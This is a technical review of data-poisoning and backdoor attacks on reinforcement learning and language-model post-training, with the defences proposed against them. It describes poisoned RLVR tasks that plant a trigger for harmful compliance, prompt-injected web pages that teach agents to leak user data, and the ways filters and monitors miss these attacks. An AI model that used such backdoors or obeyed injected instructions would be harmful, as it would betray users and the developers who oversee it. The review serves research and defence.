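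When all the machines answer the same questions, poisoned answers compete with honest ones, and the attack fails if the attacker supplies very few. When each machine chooses its own questions, the attacker fills whole groups of answers and can include deliberate failures to raise the advantage of the poisoned ones. The wrong-sum attack works only when machines choose their own questions, and it lost little strength as the attacker's share of the machines fell.

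The token check requires every machine to have the same model. Each machine runs the incoming answers through its own copy and rejects any token that is not among the 50 most likely at that point. An odd phrase fails this test, but "5" is a plausible enough token after "2 + 2 =" to pass. The long answers also pass because the attacker generated them with the same model, sampling 80 answers to each question and sending the longest of those with the highest reward.

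The judge, a larger model with 14 billion weights, criticises each answer and then accepts or rejects it. Rejected answers get a reward of zero. In a separate test, the judge accepted 1.5% of answers with the wrong sum and 3.8% of those with the planted phrase, but it also rejected a quarter of the honest solutions. When it did not write a criticism first, it accepted 86% of the answers with the planted phrase. A judge with 32 billion weights still accepted 37% of them, perhaps because it mainly checked the mathematics.

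Blagoev and colleagues claim in their abstract that the defences prevent every attack except the one that lengthens answers. This overstates the results, because the token check did not stop the wrong-sum attack, and the attack succeeded for half the run despite the judge. They also tested only attackers who were unaware of the defences, and they acknowledge that an attacker might write answers that manipulate the judge. They suggest that machines with exactly reproducible calculations could regenerate one another's answers and compare them, but they did not build such a system.

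### Poisoned tasks with an honest grader

A developer who generates every answer in-house still needs a source of tasks. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, planted a backdoor by adding 200 poisoned tasks to the training set. Their attacker does not change the grader or the training code, or supply answers for the model to imitate.

Each poisoned task combines an ordinary problem, such as a maths question, with a harmful request. The trigger is a set of instructions and worked examples in the prompt, which lead the model either to respond to both parts or to refuse and stop. The grader checks only whether the answer to the ordinary problem is correct, so a refusal scores 0 and a harmful response that also solves the problem scores 1.

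If one of four responses complies and solves the problem while the other three refuse, the harmful response has an advantage of +1.73 and each refusal has −0.58, the same values as in the earlier example. The model becomes more likely to comply when the trigger is present, although no part of the grader rewards harm.

The attack works only if the model complies some of the time, because the advantages are all zero when every response in the group is a refusal. Guo and colleagues therefore tested candidate tasks on several Llama 3 models, kept those that had produced responses that were both harmful and correct, and chose the 200 whose results varied most. Omitting the check for harmful, correct responses reduced the backdoor's success on one set of harmful requests from 59% to 9%, while omitting the selection for varied results reduced it to 43%.

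The 200 tasks made up 2.4% of the mixed training data for maths, 2.0% for programming and 1.5% for science, so the abstract's "less than 2%" is accurate for only some of the experiments. The table gives the results for maths. A higher safety score means safer behaviour when the trigger is absent.

| Model | Harmful responses with trigger, clean training | Harmful responses with trigger, poisoned training | Safety score without trigger, clean / poisoned | Maths score, clean / poisoned |
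|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.5% | 74.4% | 32.5 / 32.1 | 62.1 / 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.6% | 67.1% | 33.5 / 33.2 | 64.7 / 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.2% | 64.3% | 37.1 / 36.8 | 68.5 / 68.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.7% | 73.2% | 28.2 / 27.6 | 21.3 / 21.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 10.7% | 75.7% | 22.6 / 22.1 | 37.9 / 38.1 |

The developer would not notice the poisoning from either the maths score or the ordinary safety score. Clean maths training lowered the Llama model's safety score from 27.6 to 22.6, ten times as much as the poisoned tasks did.

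Guo and colleagues state that the trigger reduces safety by 73% on average. In their figures, across all five models and three subjects, the rate of harmful responses rises from about 15% after clean training to 69% after poisoned training, an increase of 54 percentage points. Part of the trigger's effect does not come from the poisoning. On one set of requests, adding the trigger raised an unpoisoned Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful responses from 2% to 18%. After poisoning, the rate with the trigger was 59%.

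The attack's success depended more on the number of poisoned tasks than on their share of the data. With 200 poisoned tasks, it worked about equally well in training sets of different sizes. The backdoor also worked for kinds of harm outside the main tests. On two collections of harmful agentic and programming tasks, the poisoned Qwen2.5-3B complied 82% of the time when triggered, compared with 39% for a model that had learned the backdoor by imitating 200 poisoned examples.

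The paper tests four existing defences and proposes none of its own. Two add protective instructions to the prompt, and two target backdoors. The defences left the attack's success rate between 56.5% and 61.5%, compared with 69% in the main test of the same model. The two backdoor defences worked much better against the version learned by imitation, reducing its success rate from 79% to 28.5% and 23.5%.

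The attack's main weakness may be its trigger, which is a long set of instructions rather than a word or two. Guo and colleagues admit that this makes it easier to detect. Someone who read the poisoned tasks would also see harmful requests attached to maths problems, but a developer who checked only the grader and the reference answers would find nothing wrong.

### Preference labels and tasks

Most earlier attacks on this stage of training corrupt preference labels, the records of which answer people preferred. In *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025), for example, the attacker adds angry wording to violent requests and switches the labels so that the harmful answer is marked as preferred.

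Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, describe GRPO as essentially "robust to preference data poisoning by construction". With rule-based rewards, GRPO uses no outside preference labels, so an attacker has no labels to flip. Their claim assumes that one trusted party runs the training, so it does not cover the setting of *Hail to the Thief*, where untrusted machines take part.

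The claim holds for labels but not for poisoning in general. The training in *Backdoors in RLVR* meets the claim's conditions because one party runs it, the rewards follow fixed rules, and there are no preference labels. The attack still succeeds because the attacker writes some of the tasks. In this case the tasks damage the model's alignment, which contradicts Sanderson and colleagues' stronger claim that an attacker on alignment training has "no injection surface".

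### Web pages and tools that contaminate training traces

Before reinforcement learning, developers often train an agent to imitate traces, which are records of another agent's observations and actions. *Malice in Agentland* measures how well an attacker can corrupt these traces through the "teacher" agent that produces them.

The attacker hides instructions in a web page or in a tool's output. A larger "teacher" model follows them and sends a user's private data to an outside server, and the trace of its actions records this as part of a successful task. A smaller "student" model is then trained on the traces.

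The paper tests this in two simulated settings. In the first, a customer service agent works for an online shop, and 200 of its 4,000 traces (5%) were poisoned. After training, the student, Qwen2.5-7B, leaked data in every task where the hidden instructions appeared. In the second, an agent browses websites, and 1,242 of 54,000 samples (2.3%) were poisoned. The student, Llama-3.1-8B, leaked data in 92% of tasks.

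The trigger is the hidden text itself, so an untrained student might obey it too. The paper reports that before training, the students already leaked data in 17% of the shop tasks and 41% of the browsing tasks. Training on the poisoned traces therefore made an existing weakness much worse. It also raised the students' success at ordinary tasks from 23% to 44% in the shop and from 0.6% to 16% on the websites, so a developer who looked only at task success would probably be pleased.

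The poisoned browsing traces had already passed two rounds of automatic review. One model assigned each trace a goal, and another judged whether the trace achieved it. Neither checked for attacks, so the paper also ran four safety filters over the data. The best one found 69% of the poisoned browsing samples with no false alarms, but only 10% of the poisoned shop traces. Another filter found 21% of the shop traces but also flagged half of the clean ones, apparently because customers' addresses and card numbers triggered it. The other two found none of the poisoned samples.

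Even the best filter would leave about 380 poisoned browsing samples. In a separate experiment, in which the attacker edited the training data directly, the attack needed at least 225 poisoned samples to have any effect on the browsing agent, and 454 were enough for a 99% success rate. Against the shop agent, the attack's success rate jumped from 1% with 80 poisoned traces to 97% with 100. A filter that removes most of the poisoned data can therefore still fail, although removing slightly more might defeat the attack completely.

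Filters that monitor the trained agent as it runs did little better. One reduced the leak rate on websites from 92% to 85%, and neither of the two tested had any effect in the shop. The paper offers no defence of its own, but recommends judging each action against the user's goal and everything the agent has done so far. Sending data to a server can be part of a normal task, so a filter that checks only that step has little information for telling a leak from normal activity.

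### Whether later training removes the backdoor

*Malice in Agentland* tests whether reinforcement learning corrects what the agent learned from bad traces. It trains the agent with GRPO on 200 clean shop tasks without the trigger. The reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

| Stage | Task success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| After one pass through the tasks | 44.6% | 99.7% |
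| After two passes | 45.6% | 99.7% |
| After three passes | 45.3% | 99.6% |

The agent became better at its job and kept the backdoor. Its starting scores match those of the model trained on directly edited data, not the one trained on traces from a corrupted environment. The result probably applies to both models, because GRPO would treat them the same way. The trigger never appeared during this training, so the agent never leaked data and the updates never made leaking less likely. Adding the trigger to some tasks might not have removed the backdoor either, because an agent that leaks data and completes the task gets the same reward, and therefore the same advantage, as one that only completes it.

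Sanderson and colleagues found a seemingly opposite result. They poisoned 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and the model then complied with more than 90% of triggered requests. Further training on clean preference data reduced that rate to almost zero, both with PPO and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on people's choices without a separate reward model.

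The difference may come from what the later training rewarded. The preference data contained many harmful requests and favoured safer answers, so it acted directly on the behaviour the backdoor had changed, whereas the shop tasks rewarded only completed orders. The two papers also used different models and backdoors, so this explanation needs a direct test.

Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of the refusal examples and then switched the labels on 1% of the preference pairs. After DPO, a small Qwen3 model complied with every triggered request. Using the whole 1.5% budget on preference labels gave 93% compliance, while poisoning up to 4% of the refusal examples alone gave 0%. Clean preference training had suppressed the backdoor without erasing it. With PPO, neither kind of poisoning had much effect alone, but the two together worked. A developer who tests each stage separately could therefore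 judge both attacks harmless and still end up with a backdoored model.

### Customers who supply a harmful environment

A malicious customer of a training service controls both the prompts and the rewards. *Bait* shows that this control is enough to remove a model's safety training for as little as $20.

The attack used Tinker, a commercial service, and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. The environment sent harmful requests and used a reward model that gave higher scores to more harmful answers. On three sets of harmful requests, the model's harmfulness score rose from 5.3 to 53.0, from 0.2 to 67.7 and from 0.3 to 79.2. The paper reports an average increase of 66.4 points, but its starting average omits the first set, and the correct increase is 64.7 points.

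The trained model also helped with software exploitation, which the researchers did not find in the training requests. Its written reasoning shifted from planning a refusal to planning to comply, although the reward model saw only the final answers. *Bait* calls this shift surprising, but GRPO would produce it if the reasoning was part of the trained text, because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage.

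The provider can't see the customer's reward function, but it can test how that function behaves. The proposed defence, also called Bait, mixes openly harmful answers from another model into the group that the environment scores. It then calculates

δ = average reward of the bait answers − average reward of the model's own answers.

If δ is zero or more, the provider reverses the sign of every reward in the group. Suppose the environment gives a reward of 9 to a bait answer and rewards of 0, 0 and 2 to three of the model's own answers. Then δ is about 8.3, and the model's rewards become 0, 0 and −2. The answer the customer wanted to encourage now has the lowest reward of the three. The update does not use the bait answers.

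Outsiders cannot change how Tinker generates answers, so the defence was tested on a separate system with models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. On average, one prompt in five was harmful, and the rest came from an ordinary task. Six of the 24 answers in each group could be bait.

| Ordinary task | Harmfulness without defence | Harmfulness with Bait | Task accuracy without defence | Task accuracy with Bait |
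|---|---|---|---|---|
| EZPoints (arithmetic card game) | 28.6 | 6.8 | 91.9% | 95.7% |
| AlfWorld (household tasks in text) | 59.4 | 14.5 | 50.1% | 49.1% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 61.1 | 22.0 | 62.0% | 61.1% |

On the card game, the defended model was about as safe as before training, when it scored 6.75. The WebShop result is less reliable, with a standard deviation of 14 points over three runs. The defence increased computing time by about 4% and memory use by 47%, mainly because the provider has to keep a second model loaded.

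Early in training, the defence wrongly flagged up to 75% of the groups from ordinary tasks, but this did little damage. At that stage, the model usually fails every attempt and the bait answers fail too, so δ is zero, and reversing the sign of a zero reward changes nothing.

*Bait* also tests an attacker who knows about the defence and sets the highest rewards in each group to zero, expecting most of them to belong to bait answers. At most, this raised the share of harmful groups that escaped detection from about 5% to 31%. But it also removed the rewards from the model's own most harmful answers, so the model learned less of what the attacker wanted. Its harmfulness score stayed at 6.2 with six bait answers per group, but reached 13.7 with only one.

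This is the only informed attacker in the tests. Another informed attacker might recognise the bait answers by their style, since a different model writes them, and lower the rewards for those answers only. The paper leaves other such attacks to future work.

### Checking an environment from a third party

A developer who buys or downloads an environment can inspect more of it than a training service can, because the developer has the tasks, tools and grader. The published experiments indicate what individual technical checks could find, but they do not test the review procedures that AI companies follow.

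Reading the grader's code would probably expose a reward function that favours harmful answers, unless the function is a neural network, as in the Tinker attack. It would not expose poisoned tasks, because their grader is not corrupted. It would also miss changes made to a web page after the review. Similarly, the owner of the planted code library in *Hail to the Thief* could add malicious code once the model was in use.

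The idea behind *Bait* could also work as a test before training. The developer could submit refusals and harmful answers to a sample of tasks and see which score higher. Tasks like those in *Backdoors in RLVR* should stand out, because a harmful response that solves the maths problem outscores a refusal, although *Bait* does not test this case. The sample would have to be large, because if 2.4% of the tasks are poisoned, a random sample of 50 has about a 30% chance of containing none, while a sample of 200 has less than a 1% chance.

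This test would miss the data leaks in *Malice in Agentland*, because leaking does not change the reward. To find them, the developer would have to record what an agent does in the environment, including every connection it opens, and compare that with what the task requires.

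## How much corruption a learning algorithm can withstand

A developer who can't check every reward and transition can use a learning algorithm that tolerates some false ones. Theorists have worked out how much performance such algorithms can lose for a given amount of corruption by an attacker.

### Regret and the corruption level

The usual measure of the loss is regret. Suppose training consists of T episodes, each a run of H steps. V* is the expected return of the best policy, and V(πₜ) is that of the policy the learner follows in episode t. Regret is the sum over all episodes of

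V* − V(πₜ).

Both returns in the regret are measured here in the true environment, so low regret means that the attacker has done little damage. The earlier analysis of attacks on learners measured regret in the poisoned environment, where low regret meant that the attack was working. Without an attack, the regret of a good algorithm grows roughly as √T over T episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

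The corruption level C is the total amount the attacker changes. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) counts the episodes in which the attacker changes anything. Later papers add up the sizes of the changes instead, so values of C from different papers are not directly comparable.

Even in a problem with one state, no algorithm can avoid a loss proportional to C. If the attacker makes two actions look equally good for the first C episodes, the learner can only guess between them. When rewards depend linearly on d features of the action, the lower bound on regret grows as d√T + dC, according to *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026).

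### Why early corruption can do lasting damage

Many algorithms explore by optimism. For each action, the learner takes the average reward so far and adds a bonus that shrinks as N, the number of times it has tried that action, grows. It then chooses the action with the highest total. If the rewards are uncorrupted, this total almost never falls below the action's true value.

Suppose that each episode lasts one step and that two actions have average rewards of 0.9 and 0.5. Over a million episodes, UCBVI, the standard algorithm that Lykouris and colleagues build on, would add a bonus of about √(19/N) to the average reward observed for an action tried N times, then choose the action with the higher total. The attacker replaces the better action's reward with 0 whenever the learner tries it. After 77 tries, that action's total is just under 0.5, below the other action's total. Its bonus can't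 change until the learner tries it again, so the learner keeps choosing the other action. The 77 false rewards therefore make the learner lose an average of 0.4 in nearly every episode, or about 400,000 in all.

The remedy is a wider confidence interval. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, C false ones can shift an average over N tries by at most C/N, so a learner given C can add C/N to the bonus. With C = 77, the learner in the example keeps trying the better action until true rewards outweigh the false ones. The wider bonus also makes it try the worse action about 193 more times (77/0.4). Each of these tries adds 0.4 to the loss, for a total of about 77. Ignoring constants, the attacker would now have to corrupt roughly 400,000 episodes to cause a loss of 400,000.

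### Why corrupted transitions are harder to handle

If an attacker changes only rewards, a given policy still visits each state as often as before on average, so the learner's knowledge of where its actions lead remains valid. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, note that algorithms can handle arbitrary rewards in every episode with almost no increase in regret, the shortfall in reward relative to the best fixed policy for those rewards.

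A false transition sends the learner to a different state, which affects every later reward in the episode. By changing the transitions at a single step, an attacker can make the same policy reach a state often in one episode and rarely in the next. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, explain that the main algorithms for changing rewards rely on these frequencies staying fixed. If the attacker can choose every transition in every episode, the best achievable regret by the strictest benchmark grows as

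√((S·A)ᴴ · T),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. With ten states, two actions and ten steps, it would take about ten trillion episodes for the average loss to fall below 1, ignoring constants. Researchers therefore limit the attacker to a total corruption of C.

Choosing at random among the actions that might still be best is a simple defence that works with one state but not with longer episodes. Lykouris and colleagues prove that its regret can grow exponentially with the episode length H. If success requires the right choice between two actions at each of 20 steps, random choices succeed about once in a million episodes.

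### Learners that assume different corruption levels

In practice, C is unknown, so Lykouris and colleagues run about log T learners in parallel, each more cautious than the one before. Learner ℓ keeps data from roughly one episode in 2^ℓ. If the attacker corrupts 1,000 episodes, learner 10's data will include about one of them on average, so a slightly wider bonus is enough to protect it, but it learns slowly. It passes learner 9 a list of the actions that might still be best in each state, learner 9 shortens the list for learner 8, and so on. A fast learner misled by corrupted data can then choose only from actions that the more cautious learners have not ruled out.

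However, the learners may visit different states, and a cautious learner can't correct a fast one in states the cautious one has never visited. The algorithm therefore sometimes switches to a more cautious learner mid-episode.

Leaving out constants, logarithms and the effects of S, A and H, the resulting regret is at most

(1 + C)·√T + C².

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and a second version covers environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features. The attacker may see the learner's policy, including its probabilities, before each episode, but must choose the changes before the learner acts. Wei and colleagues point out that this bound is useful only when C is smaller than √T.

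Their own algorithm reduces the bound to √T + C in finite environments, again without knowing C, which matches the known lower bound. It also runs several learners, each with a proven bound for a different assumed corruption level, and picks one in each episode. If one learner falls further behind the others than its bound allows, its assumed corruption level is too low.

The attacker must again choose the changes before the learner acts, and false rewards must stay within the normal range. For each episode, C includes the largest change to any state-action pair, even one the learner never visits. For linear environments, the practical version of the algorithm has a weaker bound of √((1 + C)·T). Wei and colleagues also achieve √T + C there, but only with a computationally inefficient algorithm.

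### The scale of the loss

Suppose training lasts a million episodes, with returns between 0 and 1, and the attacker changes 1% of the episodes by one unit each. Ignoring constants, the √T term is 1,000 and C is 10,000, so the bound is 11,000, or 0.011 per episode. The practical bound for linear environments is about 100,000. The bound of Lykouris and colleagues is 110 million, which is uninformative because the learner can lose at most a million.

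The average loss need not vanish with longer training if the attacker keeps corrupting the same share of it.

| Episodes | √T | C, if 1% of episodes are corrupt | Average loss at 1% | Average loss if only 100 episodes are ever corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.011 | 0.0011 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 1 million | 0.0101 | 0.0001 |

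The missing constants can be large. For one of the learners that Wei and colleagues use, the bound multiplies C by S·A, the number of states times the number of actions. With 100 states and four actions, the corruption term in the million-episode example becomes 4 million, again more than the learner could lose. So the bounds are better evidence of how the loss grows than of how large it would be in a particular system.

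They also offer little protection against a small, permanent change. An attacker who adds 0.5 to every move left from the middle of the corridor corrupts every episode, so C grows in proportion to T. Schlisselberg and colleagues raise the same objection for transitions, since a large change at even one state in every episode makes the bound useless. In their alternative model, the attacker has complete control of the transitions at a fixed number of steps, Λ, in each episode. If these steps are consecutive and the learner knows which they are, regret grows as

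√(H²·S³·A^(Λ+1)·T).

With ten states, two actions, ten steps and Λ = 1, the average loss falls below 1 after about 400,000 episodes, compared with ten trillion when the attacker controls every step.

However, this result doesn't rule out an attacker forcing a policy on the learner, because Schlisselberg and colleagues measure regret under the transitions and losses the attacker chose.

### Giving uncertain records less weight

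A false record does the most harm when the learner has few others like it. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that gives less weight to records with few others like them when it learns a model of the transitions. It measures how much candidate models disagree about a new record compared with their disagreement about earlier ones. If the new disagreement is relatively large, the record counts for less.

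The regret again grows as √T + C, and Ye and colleagues prove that the added C is unavoidable. Their attacker is stronger in one respect, because it sees the agent's action before changing the transition. But the agent must already know the true rewards, and the true transition rule must be among the candidate models. No candidate's probability for a transition can be too many times larger or smaller than the true probability. C measures relative changes, so doubling a probability from 1% to 2% counts as much as doubling it from 40% to 80%.

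The attacker also can't create transitions that are impossible in the true environment. This excludes the earlier attack that made "stay" sometimes lead to state C, because "stay" never leads there without the attack. It doesn't exclude the method of Li and colleagues, which reports only reachable states.

For an agent that learns from n stored trajectories, the same weighting limits the extra loss from corruption to about C/n, provided the data cover the environment well.

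*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) uses similar weights for preference labels. In each of K episodes, a person compares the agent's run with a fixed reference run. The attacker can reverse at most C of the K answers. The learner sets each comparison's weight before it sees the answer, so reversing that answer can't affect the weight.

Their agent maximises its average return over the worst fraction α of runs, rather than over all runs. The regret grows as

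(d/κ)·√(K/α) + d·C/(κ·α),

where d is the number of features that determine the reward and κ is the minimum rate at which preferences respond to differences in reward. At α = 0.2, the corruption term is five times as large as it would be for the ordinary average, while the first term is only 2.2 times as large. The theorem requires a reward that is linear in known features, a correct upper limit on C, and genuine transitions.

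Ni and Lai's experiments used a two-step task with nine options and four outcomes. With 20 reversed answers in 6,000 episodes and known transitions, the average regret under four kinds of attack was between 2,603 and 2,700. A version that allowed for corruption but gave every comparison the same weight had about twice the regret. A learner that ignored the possibility of corruption sometimes had lower regret than the robust ones, even though its confidence intervals became wrong under heavier corruption. Over short training runs, protecting against corruption can therefore add more regret than the attack does.

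### Robust averages in Q-learning

Q-learning updates its value estimates with each new reward, so a single enormous false reward can distort them badly. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, Maity and Mitra (2026) replace the latest reward with a trimmed average of all the rewards recorded for that state and action. They use half of these rewards to set upper and lower cut-offs, then average the rewards in the other half that fall between the cut-offs. If the average lies outside a plausible range, they replace it with zero. This range narrows as the learner collects more data.

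Each reward is false with the same probability ε, which must be below one half. The attacker can choose any false value, however large, but not which records to falsify. The transitions are genuine, the learner knows an upper limit on ε, and every action in every state keeps occurring. Maity and Mitra bound the error in the action values instead of the regret. One part of the error shrinks as 1/√T, and the other stays at about

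σ·√ε / (λ·(1 − γ)),

where σ is the spread of the true rewards and λ is the share of steps spent on the least-visited pair of state and action.

The lasting error grows with the square root of ε, the fraction of rewards corrupted, so corrupting 1% of them contributes a factor of 0.1. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the error is then about σ/λ, where λ is the share of steps spent on the rarest state-action pair. If that share is 1%, the error is about 100σ. Maity and Mitra prove that an error of about σ·√ε/(1 − γ) is unavoidable, but their lower bound doesn't include the division by λ.

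If the true rewards have no random variation, the median of the recorded rewards for each state-action pair equals the true reward as long as most of those records are true. In the corridor, using the median would protect against an attacker who falsified 40% of the rewards at random. It would not protect against the extra 0.5 for moving left from the middle square, because every record of that move includes the extra amount.

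Limiting the size of each change can also protect a learner. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) proves that reward poisoning can't force a target policy if every change is smaller than a threshold. In the earlier example of states A and B, an attacker who can change each reward by less than 0.275 can't make "go" the better action. Above a second, higher threshold, an attack is possible. The paper also shows that an attacker who adapts to the learner's progress can succeed in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of states, whereas one who doesn't may need exponentially many. Testing a learner only against fixed changes could therefore make it seem safer than it is.

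### Assuming that the attacker chose the cheapest attack

In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) assume that the attacker solved the optimisation problem described earlier and made the smallest change to the rewards that forces the target policy. They measure this change by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes, and set no limit on the total corruption.

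Such an attacker makes the target policy only as good as necessary, so at least one competing policy scores below it by exactly the required margin. The defender looks for these competing policies, uses them to work out which true rewards could have led to the poisoned rewards, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case score across those possible true rewards.

In the example with A and B, the smallest attack with a margin of 0.1 cuts the reward of "stay" from 1 to 0.643, and raises that of B from 0.5 to 0.821 and that of "go" to 0.036. Going now scores 0.743 and staying 0.643. The true rewards could be these altered rewards, or any others that the same attack would have turned into them. The defence produces a mixed policy that stays with 89% probability at each step, which scores 0.698 under all the possible true rewards. Under the actual rewards, the attacker's policy scores 0.45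 and the best policy scores 1.

Banihashem and colleagues prove that the defended policy scores at least as well under the true rewards as under the poisoned ones. They tested the defence in small environments. In a navigation task with nine states, the attacker's policy had a true score of −0.26 and the best policy had 0.45. The defended policy scored significantly better than the attacker's whenever the assumed margin was large enough.

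The defender has to assume a maximum margin, and an attacker can exceed it, for example by using 0.3 when the defender allows for margins up to 0.2. This makes the attack about 31% larger in the example, but the defence then detects no tampering and returns the attacker's policy. If the defender assumes a much larger margin, the defence may treat genuine rewards as poisoned. If the rewards of 0.643, 0.036 and 0.821 were genuine, the agent would score 0.698 instead of 0.743.

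An attacker could also weaken the defence by deliberately adding random noise to the poisoned rewards, rather than making the smallest change that works. When Banihashem and colleagues added such noise, the defence became less effective because it could no longer find all the policies that trailed the attacker's target policy by exactly the margin. They leave other strategic responses, and environments too large for tables of values, to later work.

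### What the guarantees leave out

Low regret doesn't rule out a backdoor, because regret measures performance in the true environment, where the trigger may never appear. TrojDRL altered 20,000 of 80 million training states. If each step counts as an episode, a regret bound of √T + C is about 29,000, or less than 0.04% of the number of steps. An agent could meet that bound and still take the attacker's action whenever it saw the trigger. A trimmed average or median wouldn't help, since all the rewards recorded in triggered states can be false.

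The theorems also don't cover the large neural networks that developers train with PPO or GRPO. Most assume a table of states, a linear structure or a known class of models, and some require calculations that are feasible only for small problems. Ni and Lai, for example, enumerated policies in their experiment with known transitions. The failure of TRIM against Hu and colleagues' attack suggests that ideas from robust statistics may not transfer well to neural networks.

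In language model training, it can be unclear what the corruption level C should count. The grader scores the poisoned tasks in *Backdoors in RLVR* correctly, so none of the rewards is false. When a malicious customer designs the whole environment, there is no true environment to compare it with.

An attacker who can edit the training code can disable the defence by removing C/N from the bonus or giving every record full weight. If the attacker alters the policy update instead, C is zero, but the regret bound no longer applies because the program is running a different algorithm.

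## Finding and removing planted behaviour after training

A robust learning algorithm doesn't help a developer who downloads a trained policy or suspects tampering in a completed training run. That developer has to examine the agent and perhaps repair it, usually without knowing whether it contains a backdoor.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

The usual way to test an agent is to run it in its environment and record its average return. In *BIRD*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023) ran this test on agents with a TrojDRL backdoor. In Breakout, the agents averaged 298 points without the trigger and 8 with it, so a user who tested them only without the trigger would not have learned of the backdoor from their score.

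Trying out triggers one by one is impractical. A three-by-three patch of pixels, each with 256 possible shades of grey, has 256⁹ possible patterns, or about 5 × 10²¹. Testing them all at a single position on the screen would take about 150 million years at a million tests a second. A backdoor may respond to patterns close to the real trigger, which would shorten the search. But the tester doesn't know the trigger's size or position, or even whether it is an image. In a two-player game, it could be a sequence of the opponent's moves.

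*PolicyCleanse* (2022) does better with a guided search, training an opponent to look for moves that make the agent collapse. Within 2,000 training iterations, it found the trigger at least 11.6% of the time for ant-shaped robots and 36.6% of the time for humanoid ones, and it never found one in a clean agent. Finding a trigger is therefore good evidence of a backdoor, but one failed search is only weak evidence that the agent is clean. If searches succeeded independently, running 20 would find the ant's trigger more than 90% of the time.

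### Filtering what the agent observes

In *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022) try to remove the trigger from every observation before the agent acts, without looking for the trigger itself.

Suppose one corner of the camera image is always black in clean runs. A trigger that lights up that corner changes the observation in a direction in which clean observations never vary. The defender collects observations from a clean environment, works out the directions in which they vary most, and calls the space that these directions span the safe subspace. The filter replaces each observation s with its projection Ps, the part that lies in this subspace. If the trigger δ lies entirely outside it, then Pδ = 0 and

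P(s + δ) = Ps + Pδ = Ps.

The agent therefore receives the same input with or without the trigger. The defender needs no access to the weights and doesn't retrain anything.

Bharti and colleagues prove that the filtered policy comes within ε of the best possible return if the number of clean interactions is of the order of

D / ((1 − γ)⁴ · ε²),

where D is the number of values in an observation. This can be a very large number. With D = 28,000, which is realistic for an Atari game, γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the return is at most 100. Coming within 10 of the best return would take about 28 billion interactions, ignoring constants. In practice, far fewer can be enough to remove a simple patch. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, confirmed this in Breakout with 32,768 samples.

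They then defeated the filter with a different trigger, a missing tile in the wall of bricks. Missing tiles are normal in Breakout, though the game's rules make this particular gap practically impossible. The trigger lay inside the safe subspace, so the filter let it through and the agent's score did not recover. The filter also took several days to run, longer than it took to train the agent.

*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies the same method to programs that control mobile radio networks and makes the same assumption about where the trigger lies. The filter fully restored performance even with eight clean observations. Eight observations can span at most eight directions, so a very small subspace was presumably enough for that task. Camera images are much harder to compress without losing information the agent needs.

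### Reconstructing the trigger

BIRD starts from the agent's value network, which estimates future reward. A TrojDRL attacker rewards the agent for the planted behaviour in triggered states, so the value network learns to assign high values to those states. Chen and colleagues therefore search for a small, compact change to the observation that raises the estimated value as much as possible.

The search also produces a change for a clean agent, but that change should do no harm. To tell the two cases apart, BIRD runs the agent with and without the change and calculates

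φ = (return with the change − return without it) / (largest possible difference in return).

It treats the agent as backdoored if φ is −0.9 or lower.

The reconstructed trigger rarely matches the real one exactly, so an agent that unlearns it may still respond to the real trigger. But both triggers activate many of the same neurons. BIRD resets the 10 to 30 neurons that respond most strongly to the reconstructed trigger, then retrains the agent on the true rewards with that trigger present. A penalty limits changes to the agent's behaviour on clean observations. In one StarCraft task, agents won 90.7% of games in which the trigger appeared after the full treatment, but only 6.7% when Chen and colleagues left out the reset.

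The table gives average scores in four Atari games, first without the trigger and then with it.

| Game | Backdoored agent | After subspace projection | After BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 / 8 | 142 / 140 | 320 / 269 |
| Space Invaders | 610 / 19 | 238 / 325 | 529 / 543 |
| Q*bert | 13,488 / 150 | 4,941 / 6,180 | 13,389 / 12,694 |
| Seaquest | 1,719 / 146 | 932 / 853 | 1,741 / 1,686 |

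Projection weakened the trigger's effect but cut the agents' ordinary scores by roughly half or more. Retraining in a clean environment without a reconstructed trigger did almost nothing to reduce that effect, presumably because the trigger never appeared during retraining. The Breakout agent scored 10.6 with the trigger present after this retraining.

BIRD's detection results are uneven. Chen and colleagues tested it on five backdoored and five clean agents in each of nine settings. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of backdoored agents it found with the share of flagged agents that were backdoored. Some scores were perfect, but in You-Shall-Not-Pass, a two-player game, BIRD scored 0.667, the same as a detector that flags all ten agents.

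The method may also fail against backdoors that don't raise the estimated value. SleeperNets sets its rewards so that a triggered state has a value of about 1, whatever the ordinary state's value. In Daze, the trigger slightly lowers the value because the agent loses a step. A search for the highest value would tend to move away from both triggers. Both attacks are newer than BIRD, so its original tests don't show whether it works against them.

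### Learning from failed runs

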